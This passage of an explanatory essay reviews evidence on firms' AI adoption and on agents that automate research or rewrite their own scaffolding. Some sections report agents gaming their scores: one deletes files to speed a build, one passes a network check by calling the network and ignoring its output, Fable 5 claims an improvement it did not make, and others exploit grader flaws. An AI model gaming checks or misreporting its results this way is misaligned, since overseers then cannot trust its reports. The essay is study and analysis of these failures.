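Founders reported their own revenue in weekly surveys. Both groups had a reason to exaggerate because they were competing for funding. The count of AI uses is more vulnerable to biased reporting, because only the treated founders had spent weeks hearing that they should find more. Two people independently checked each reported use and removed duplicates and invalid entries, but they could not detect uses that control founders had forgotten to mention. One use they accepted was drafting answers for an accelerator application.

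Revenue gains also differed greatly between firms and were largest at the 90th percentile and above. With gains this uneven, the average can rise substantially even if the typical firm gains nothing. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 control firms, 50 earn nothing, 40 earn $1,000 each and 10 earn $10,000 each, for a total of $140,000. If the workshops raised the revenue of each of the top ten to $22,600 and did nothing for the other 90, the total would be $266,000, or 1.9 times as much.

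One startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. A blog post by thinkingaides cites a chart in the paper on the trial that puts the share of firms with any revenue at 48.1 percent in the control group and 46.6 percent in the treatment group. If those are the final figures, the workshops did not help more firms start earning, and the extra revenue came from higher average revenue among the firms that had any. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the result for paying customers, which implies that about 61 percent of control firms and 72 percent of treated firms had at least one. The trial's registration mentions only "customers", so some of them may not have paid yet.

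The registration also lists 585 firms that had already been randomly assigned, 70 more than the final sample. Buteau reports that only 1.6 percent of firms dropped out, so that rate must be measured from some point after random assignment. Losing 70 firms matters little if they left before the workshops began, but it would matter if the workshops influenced which firms stayed.

The registration listed revenue as a secondary outcome. One of the three primary outcomes was whether a firm was still operating six months after the programme, which nobody could have known when the paper came out in March 2026. Ten weeks is too short to tell whether the control firms would have found the same uses a little later. The Indian mills had missed available gains for years, while some of the AI tools in this trial were only months old. Higher revenue also does not necessarily mean higher profit, particularly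 for firms with $25,000 of free credits that will eventually run out.

These problems leave the size of the effect very uncertain, but the trial supports the explanation that firms had not noticed the gain. Nobody in a four-person firm had much to lose from a better process, and founders hoping to impress investors had a strong reason to look for one. Managers in Colombia also seem to have gained from seeing how other firms worked, though consultants helped them too.

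### An AI adviser in Kenya

Koning had also worked on an earlier trial in which entrepreneurs got an AI adviser but no examples of where to use it. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including fast-food shops and poultry farms. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The treatment group could use WhatsApp to ask unlimited questions of an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to suggest three to five practical steps each time, suited to small Kenyan firms. The control group got a standard business guide.

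On average, the adviser had no clear effect on an index of revenue and profit. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. That range excludes gains as large as the 0.5 standard deviations other researchers had found when AI helped workers with writing or customer support.

The average combined a gain of about 15 percent among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median with a loss of about 8 percent among the others. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, since chance alone would produce a gain that large about 7 times in 100.

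Both groups used the adviser, but the weaker businesses asked about harder problems. This may be why they did worse, though Otis and colleagues found the pattern only by exploring the chat logs afterwards. Following advice on escaping bankruptcy is much harder than pasting an AI-written advertisement into a message to customers, and a struggling owner has less money to lose on a bad suggestion.

The startups did not show this split. Those that started with more customers or revenue gained no more from the workshops than the others, although the largest gains went to firms that finished near the top. The workshops may have helped by showing founders uses that had worked elsewhere, while the Kenyan owners had to work out for themselves what to ask. But the startups also had newer AI models, technical training and a place in a selective programme, so the comparison between the two trials is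 only suggestive.

### Seven experiments at one online retailer

A large firm can work on the mapping problem by trying AI in many places and measuring its effect in each. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven randomized trials that an international shopping platform ran in 2023 and 2024. The trials ranged from about 30,000 to more than 13 million customers or products.

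| Use of AI | What the control group got | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a sale | An automatic message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing phone notifications | About 2,000 human-written messages | No detectable effect on sales |
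| Rewriting titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | No detectable effect on sales |
| Contesting disputed card payments | Outsourced workers, mostly using templates | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live customer service | Agents in the Philippines writing in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The largest gain came where the company had previously offered no service. Control customers who asked about a product before buying it were told that nobody could answer, because the company kept its few human agents for problems after a sale. These customers spent an average of about $1.70 each over two months, and the chatbot added roughly 27 cents. Human agents might have raised sales just as much, but 27 cents per enquiry would not have justified their pay. AI made it cheap to answer these questions, which had previously cost too much, so the company had not been neglecting a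 cheap improvement.

The results for advertising are less informative. Only about 40 percent of the customers assigned to receive AI-written notifications got them, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. The company had also not adapted its model to writing advertisements. It chose all seven uses because its managers thought them promising. The effects on sales do not include the cost of building and running the systems.

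The company employed one of the researchers and paid two others as consultants, and its own analysts produced the results for card disputes and live translation. Still, its later decisions suggest it found the technology worth paying for. Unlike most of the American cities, it kept expanding what it had tested, and it was using AI in more than 40 applications by 2024 and over 60 by 2025.

### Older factories and the productivity dip

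Established manufacturers had a harder time with an earlier kind of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on Census Bureau surveys from before ChatGPT's release, when factories mainly used AI for jobs such as spotting defects in images or predicting machine failures. By 2021, about 23 percent of plants used some AI.

Plants that used more AI were less productive than similar plants, with total factor productivity 1.33 percent lower for each standard deviation of AI use. When the researchers followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a decline of about 2 percent. Plants that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were reorganizing production.

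Another method, which compared plants by whether their managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, gave a productivity loss of 44 percent. Plants without that obstacle used more AI, and the researchers assumed that the obstacle affected productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies only to plants whose AI use depended on expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. By the same method, a one standard deviation rise in AI use would reduce a plant's profit by about $11 million, as much as the average plant earned. The researchers' checks supported their assumption, but a loss that large is hard to believe for such a modest change, and the estimates of 1 to 2 percent deserve more weight.

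Firms that were using AI in 2017 later grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. This fits a productivity J-curve, in which performance falls while a firm adjusts to a new technology and then rises above its old level. But the comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021. If some adopters failed because of the early losses, the comparison makes adoption look better than it was.

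The losses were largest in plants at least 25 years old, which also dropped some of their management practices. Fewer ordinary workers knew the production targets or took part in reviewing performance. Most improvements at the car plant had started with workers' reports, so a factory that replaces this reporting with an AI system may lose information the system does not collect.

McElheran and colleagues used the results from the Indian weaving mills to estimate how much productivity plants lost by dropping management practices. They arrived at 32 percent and concluded that the dropped practices explained roughly half of the 68 percent total loss at old plants that adopted AI. A third is a better estimate, because successive losses multiply. A plant that has lost 32 percent of its productivity must lose another 53 percent of what remains to reach a total loss of 68 percent. The link between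 AI and dropped practices is more credible than the estimate of its size, because these figures come from the less believable method.

About 43 percent of plant managers named cost as a reason for not using more AI, 28 percent had difficulty finding uses for it, 12 percent lacked expertise and 9 percent mentioned employees' attitudes. The mapping problem therefore exists outside startups, but these managers cited cost more often.

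### Managers as gatekeepers

In a larger firm, the person who discovers a use for AI often needs a manager's support to introduce it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested what might change managers' minds. They randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos. One presented evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it replaces workers, and the third neutral facts about AI companies.

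The productivity video had no significant average effect on managers' plans. Most managers already liked AI, and about three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, so they may have had little to learn from a general message. The video did make managers whose teams used little AI more willing to argue for it.

The video about job losses had a much larger effect, lowering managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. That put about two thirds of those who watched it below the control group's average. This resembles the conflict over pay in Sialkot, where cutters resisted a die that might reduce their earnings. But managers who saw the video also planned to employ fewer people, which seems inconsistent with trying to protect their teams. They may have become more pessimistic about the future in general.

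The researchers measured managers' intentions immediately after a short video and didn't check what the managers later did. Even so, the experiment suggests that an executive who promotes AI as a way to cut staff may lose the support of the managers who would have to introduce it.

### What firms report

In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function, such as sales, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which is based on a Census Bureau survey. These firms tended to be larger and employed 32 percent of workers. Most of them (57 percent) used AI in three or fewer functions.

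Few firms reported large gains. The Belfer Center (2026) summarizes a McKinsey survey in which 39 percent of companies said AI had raised their operating profit, most of them by less than 5 percent. In a Deloitte survey, 40 percent reported lower costs and 20 percent reported higher revenue. People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, most of whom reported no measurable improvement in productivity.

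Executives can easily overlook a gain of 1 or 2 percent, so company accounts are a useful check. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies in the early stages of adoption were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than those without AI, while companies that had built it deeply into their work were about 6 percent more profitable. Revenue per employee was not clearly related to AI use. The pattern looks like a J-curve, but profitable companies may also have more money and skill to devote to AI.

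*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists a study of European and American firms in which AI raised output per worker by about 4 percent, mainly in large firms. The study attributes the gain to more capital per worker, so the gain does not imply a rise in total factor productivity. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains to employees with AI skills whose work builds lasting knowledge within the firm. If they are right, a company that only buys access to AI tools should expect to gain less.

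The limited use of AI within firms is consistent with the mapping problem, but a firm that uses AI in only three functions may have good reasons to stop there, such as old systems that are expensive to connect or customers who object. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to show randomly chosen established firms the same kind of examples that the startups saw, and follow their profits long enough to include the cost of reorganizing.

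## An AI agent that found missed gains in well-tuned code

The companies in those surveys had to work out for themselves where AI could help. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, published a small program called autoresearch that leaves the search for improvements to an AI agent. He ran it for two days on his own code for training a small language model, which he thought was already well tuned, and the agent found enough small improvements to cut training time by 11 percent.

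### One file, one score and five minutes

The project has three main files. One prepares the training text and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. Another, about 630 lines long, contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's instructions to the agent in plain English. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It reads the code and the earlier results and picks a change to try, such as a different learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model).
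2. It edits the code and trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor.
3. It reads the score, which is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. A lower score means better predictions.
4. It keeps the change if the score has improved, and otherwise restores the previous version.

The agent tests each change in a five-minute trial, then keeps or reverts it. Because the time is fixed, a change that makes each training step more effective but slower is kept only if the improvement outweighs the loss from running fewer steps.

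VentureBeat reports that 126 trials in one night lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, almost 3 percent. In the two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which Karpathy then applied to a larger model. The time needed to train that model to the level of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

One user worried that so many trials would fit the model to quirks of the text used for scoring. The result on the larger model makes it unlikely that the whole gain came from such quirks, but it doesn't show that every change was a real improvement. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the changes that worked included new random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting point, and there is no reason to expect a seed that helped one model to help another.

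### The missing multiplier

One of the agent's finds was an oversight in how the model pays attention to earlier words. To predict the next word, the model scores how relevant each earlier word is and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word i = e^(c × score i) / sum of e^(c × score j) over all the words

Karpathy's code scaled quantities to a standard length before comparing them, a technique called QK-norm that limits how high a score can go. But the code had no multiplier, c, to make up for the limit, so the model spread its attention too thinly. The agent added the multiplier. If the most relevant word scores 1 and nine others score 0, the most relevant word gets 23 percent of the weight when c = 1 and 94 percent when c = 5.

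Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning AI models. Karpathy replied that his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. The multiplier supports his reply, because a program that only adjusts existing settings could not have added a missing one. But many of the agent's other changes did adjust existing settings, and older methods may be better at that. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) reports that classical search methods consistently beat language-model agents when both choose from a fixed set of options, but that the gap narrows substantially when the agents may edit the code freely.

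### A faster Liquid that nobody had released

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, ran a similar loop on Liquid, the company's template engine, which he created in 2005. Liquid fills in page designs with a shop's own content. According to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), about 120 experiments over two days produced 93 saved changes. On a benchmark, parsing and rendering took 53 percent less time, and Liquid still passed all 974 of its tests.

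Most of the changes were small. Liquid had been converting whole numbers to text each time it needed them, so the agent stored the text for 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 conversions per rendering. It also replaced the tokenizer, the code that splits a template into pieces, which cut parsing time by about 12 percent. Release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms show that the old tokenizer had been added little more than a year earlier to make Liquid faster.

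Lütke called the 53 percent benchmark result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning the changes may suit the benchmark better than real shops. By May 2026 nobody had merged them into Liquid's main code, according to Ubiratã Online (2026), and no release up to June included them.

An outside developer, jg-rp (2026), checked one part of the gain in April. *Another template tokenizer implementation* reports that the agent's tokenizer took 219 microseconds, compared with 376 for the released version. This part of the gain was therefore real, a 42 percent reduction in time. But jg-rp's own rewrite took only 196 microseconds, so the agent had not found the fastest version. The gain also depended on the test conditions. With an optional compiler for the Ruby language switched off, neither the agent's tokenizer nor the released one was faster than the method Liquid had used before both.

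The code may have been too unpleasant to maintain. Ubiratã Online quotes the developer Josh Moody, who called the code's quality "just bad". It also cites a study of 403 changes by AI agents, which found that 56 percent of them lowered a standard index of maintainability. The benchmark cannot measure whether the next person to fix a bug needs twice as long to understand the code. Lack of authority is a less likely explanation here than in the American cities, because the person who ran this trial also ran the company.

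### Google's spare computing capacity

Google did put a similar discovery from AlphaEvolve to use. In this system, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. The system keeps many versions instead of one and builds on the better ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve with autoresearch among experiments that rely on automatic scoring.

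One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A badly placed job can use up a machine's memory and leave its processors idle. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for placing jobs that, according to Google DeepMind, recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when it announced the result, so the gain had lasted much longer than a benchmark run.

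### Why the gains were still there

Karpathy's agent ran about 35 trials for each change it kept, and those changes cut training time by an average of only about 0.6 percent each. Few people would run that many failed trials for such a small gain.

Testing the changes by hand might not have been worth the time either. Suppose a person spends ten minutes on each trial and earns $60 an hour. Trying 700 changes would take 117 hours and cost $7,000. If one training run costs $50, an 11 percent saving is worth $5.50, so the work would pay for itself after about 1,270 runs. An agent that did the same work for $300 would pay for itself after about 55. These prices are invented, but they show how a small gain can become worth pursuing only when the search gets cheaper. If that was the case here, Karpathy was right to leave most of the changes undone.

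The hidden-cost explanation doesn't fit everything the agents found. Google could have paid many engineers to recover 0.7 percent of its capacity. Karpathy could have added the multiplier in minutes if he had noticed it was missing.

David Cortés, an engineer at Shopify, describes an improvement that everyone wanted but nobody had made. He ran an AI agent in a loop on the build process for Polaris, a set of interface components, which initially took 19.1 seconds. The agent found that the process was compiling components that another program then compiled again, and converting 580 files when only 105 needed it. Fixing such problems made the build 65 percent faster. Cortés wrote of this kind of work, "It's valuable, everyone agrees it's valuable, but it's boring", and said that it competes with work on new features. The saving was modest, about 12 seconds per build if the 65 percent refers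 to the original 19.1 seconds, whereas the delay that had first annoyed Cortés was a 30-minute round of checks.

### When a loop can do the work

Karpathy argues that agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Evaluation has to be fast and cheap because about 97 percent of his agent's changes failed. Each trial took five minutes, so the agent could run about 100 a night. By contrast, a city that tests a new tax letter has to wait for residents to respond.

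The score must also be trustworthy. Cortés's agent sometimes sped up the build by deleting many files, and he had to discard those changes. Ubiratã Online describes a worse case, in which a user asked an agent to train a neural network to play the board game Gomoku. The agent wrote a conventional game-playing program instead and won 99.3 percent of its games. When the user added a check that the network was running, the agent called the network once and ignored its output, so every version that passed the test looked like progress even though the network had no effect on play.

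Mistakes in software are also easy to undo, because the agent can restore the old file exactly. The car plant had no such option when it added a new model and defects in its existing models rose for weeks. The new multiplier in Karpathy's attention formula also didn't reduce anyone's pay, whereas the cutters in Sialkot stood to lose pay from the better die and had to cooperate for it to work. The changes to Liquid could still burden its maintainers, who would have to work with the new code.

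### Where the loops level off

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes such a loop as greedy hill-climbing, because it accepts only changes that immediately improve the score. This rule keeps the loop simple, but it can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose change A worsens the score by 0.002 and change B worsens it by 0.001, but together they improve it by 0.005. An agent that tests A, reverts it, and then tests B will reject both. The steel mills that tried teams without job security could likewise miss the benefit of combining complementary practices.

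Longer experiments on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, show how progress slows. METR (2026), which tests AI models, notes that by April agents had received credit for four recent records on the contest's main leaderboard. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs in a version where agents may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model after each step) and related settings. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, but it built on methods that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

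For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 newer models without internet access. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. The table shows how much faster four of the leading models improved on the first day than afterwards.

| Model | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
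| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 75 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |

All four slowed down sharply, but none had stopped improving. Prime Intellect usually started several runs and continued the one that was ahead after a day, so the first-day results look somewhat better than those of a typical run.

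The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and differed more in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, which was sometimes caused by a bug they had introduced. Stronger models retested failed ideas after the code had changed, and they removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, so a capable agent can partly overcome the limits of a greedy rule.

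Ideas worth testing also become harder to identify late in a search. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) gave a language model pairs of proposed changes, only one of which had worked. On a set of 296 pairs, the model picked the right one 79.5 percent of the time when its repeated judgements agreed. On a fuller set of 366 pairs, its judgement was substantially weaker for changes from late in the search. Ji and Ding then had agents compare several ideas before each run and review similar past attempts. Over 4,000 training runs, this led to better final results on three tasks for the same number of runs.

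### Research without a five-minute score

Many research questions have no single number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

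The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They had AI review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later criticized, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would not have changed the outcome.

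The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of the failures when run on one of the questions.

A numerical score is not always enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test for the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to invent a way of further training a language model. Their results were compared with those of a recent human method that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each agent could use 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement, although it claimed one. Both also repeated nearly identical runs to try for a lucky score.

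The same model, Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record in the speedrun, where its best run used at most about 1,700 processor hours. So the amount of computing does not explain the difference. The speedrun rewarded agents for combining and tuning known methods, while the Epoch test required a new one.

These results may soon be out of date, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) describes fast progress in the relevant skills. Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several bad results, just as the engineering team in the competency trap abandoned a better method before getting it to work.

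## AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

Karpathy's agent could change the training code of a language model, but it worked from fixed instructions that he had written. Other researchers have let agents run a similar loop on themselves. The model stays fixed, and the agent edits its own scaffolding, which is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the code that controls what happens next. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that such changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo than retraining the model. An agent of this kind would change its own routines, a job the Indian mills needed consultants to do.

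### A program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, they could run it on its own code:

new improver = old improver applied to old improver

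Each improver's score measured how well it improved solutions to test problems. With OpenAI's GPT-4, average performance rose over three rounds. One of the better improvers also helped with five problems not used in its development. It raised the score on one from 21 to 75 percent, but on another only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent.

With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3 percent. The model sometimes proposed edits that did little harm to the short test solutions but damaged the longer improver. The loop therefore needs a model that is already fairly good at editing the improver's code.

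### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind takes half its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for an AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system began with one simple coding agent and repeated four steps 80 times:

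1. It picks parents from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads a parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.

A child joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, whereas Karpathy's loop would have reverted the change. The system picks parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and few working children:

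weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The table applies this rule to an invented archive of three agents.

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

The best agent has already had four chances to produce something better, so the system is more likely to try the runner-up. It could even try the weakest agent.

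Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent so far as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
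| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row had to build on its latest agent, however bad it was, so its result overstates the need for an archive. The version that always picks the best agent is closer to a keep-or-revert loop, and it achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain. The archive still helped the full system find its best SWE-bench agent, which descended from two agents that had scored worse than their own parents.

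Letting improved agents make the edits also seems to have helped, since the version in which the starting agent made every edit gained less. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps on that benchmark are probably not due to chance. The main SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Most of the improvements the system found were probably already familiar to engineers. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while later versions could view selected lines and replace short passages. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, which raises the score partly by using more computation. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept the starting agent simple, and the final one was only about as good as an open-source agent that people had built.

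The search cost $22,000, and whether it was worth that depends on how much work the agent then does. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or $5.83 a task. At that price, a solved task costs $29 with a 20 percent success rate and $12 with a 50 percent rate, so the search would pay for itself after about 1,250 solved tasks. It would take more if the final agent's repeated attempts made each task more expensive. A new model can also exceed the gain without a search. By August 2026, a small open model with a starting scaffold solved 68 percent of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks before any search began.

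### From one archive to hidden grading

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that an agent that solves many tasks may still be bad at producing better agents. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants have done. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that bases each edit either on a weakness that recurs across several failed tasks or on a comparison between a failed attempt and another agent's attempt at the same task.

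Liu and colleagues gave both the Huxley and Mendel systems the same model and 200 evaluations. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley system raised the score from 51 to 78 percent, and the Mendel system raised it from 51 to 93 percent. The Mendel agent also scored 93 percent on all 225 Polyglot tasks, most of which were not in the original 60. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the score rose from 17 to 27 percent with the Mendel agent and fell from 17 to 13 percent with the Huxley agent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Cost limited how many times Liu and colleagues could repeat the searches.

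All these systems keep part of the improvement procedure fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a proposed change, and they designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too, so the agent could change how it looked for improvements, but the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

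Zhang and colleagues tested this on predicting which research papers a conference had accepted. The median score on new papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version of the older system that people had adapted to the task. The difference between the two systems could be due to chance. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so some of the rise came from learning to use that format.

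Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran one of the strictest tests so far. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so it cannot raise its score just by spending more, and it is scored on data it never sees. Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used to choose the rewrites.

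This is stronger evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine's that people had missed an available gain, because the comparison is with a product that skilled people had been trying to improve. It is weaker evidence that an agent's improvements help it make further ones, because the engineers' agent wrote the rewrites in that run, not the agent being improved. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the discovered agents write the rewrites, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than the engineers' agent.

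### When the best score is luck

A loop that keeps the highest score can report progress when nothing has improved. Suppose an agent produces 20 variants of itself that are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 50 percent, and tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate:

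50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59 percent

The agent seems to have gained nine points, but the winning variant's expected score on new tasks is still 50 percent. The lucky score can also block later progress, because a variant with a true pass rate of 55 percent, a real improvement, would beat the record of 59 percent less than one time in five.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is much too large to be mostly luck, but luck may have inflated it. The score rose by 24 points on the Polyglot tasks that guided the search and by 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, on the full benchmark. The difference may also come from changes that worked better on the chosen tasks than on others.

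The remedy is to report results on tasks that weren't used to choose the winner. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) did this in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, with twelve runs for each of two models on two coding benchmarks. Their best method gained between 4 and 8 points on the reserved tasks. This practice seems to be uncommon. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) cites an audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents, most of which had at least two evaluation flaws.

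### Good proposals that the loop cannot recognize

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined seven methods for improving scaffolding across 1,030 runs. They wanted to know whether the methods stall because the agents run out of good ideas or because the tests cannot pick out the good ones.

One experiment tested 100 generated skills (written instructions for handling a kind of task) on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, trying each skill 16 times on each of 10 new tasks. Picking a skill at random gave a success rate of 49.2 percent, while picking the best of the 100 for each task gave 61.8 percent. About nine points of that difference would have appeared by chance even if all the skills were equally good. The remaining 3.4 points came from real differences between the skills.

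The usual selection rules identified the improvements no better than chance. Given two candidates, rules based on one or two test attempts picked the better one 49 to 50 percent of the time, and AI judges did so 45 to 49 percent of the time. This resembles the explanation that managers had not noticed a gain, except that the system had already written down and tested the improvement.

Larger tests can help a system select edits that improve its performance. *Scale and Selection* (2026) describes an agent that controlled a simulated robot in a kitchen. When the system kept every edit and tested on 100 cases, success fell from 42 to 38 percent in ten rounds. With only five cases to learn from, it fell from 40 percent to zero within 20 rounds. When the system kept only the edits that raised the score on 100 cases, success on new cases rose from 51 to 67 percent. Selection was still far from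 perfect, since accepted versions averaged 54 percent on new cases and rejected versions averaged 51 percent.

The same noise makes it hard to say which method is best. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the median lead of a new method over its closest rival was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, single runs of the same method typically have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true lead of 3.4 points, researchers would need

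2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23 runs of each method

Only 6 of the 171 published results averaged more than one run.

Some published gains were much too large to be luck but often had little to do with ability. Agents have also raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the work better. Zeng and colleagues found that adding a single sentence to the starting agent's instructions typically reproduced 90 percent of a reported gain. The sentence often told the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted. After they corrected the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

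### A fixed workshop or a growing one

Even with perfect tests, an agent might run out of improvements to make. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that self-revision levels off if the set of programs an agent can reach stays fixed, but may not if the set keeps expanding. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffolding to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful.

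The argument for levelling off needs only arithmetic. If quality has a maximum, then

sum of all future gains ≤ maximum quality − present quality

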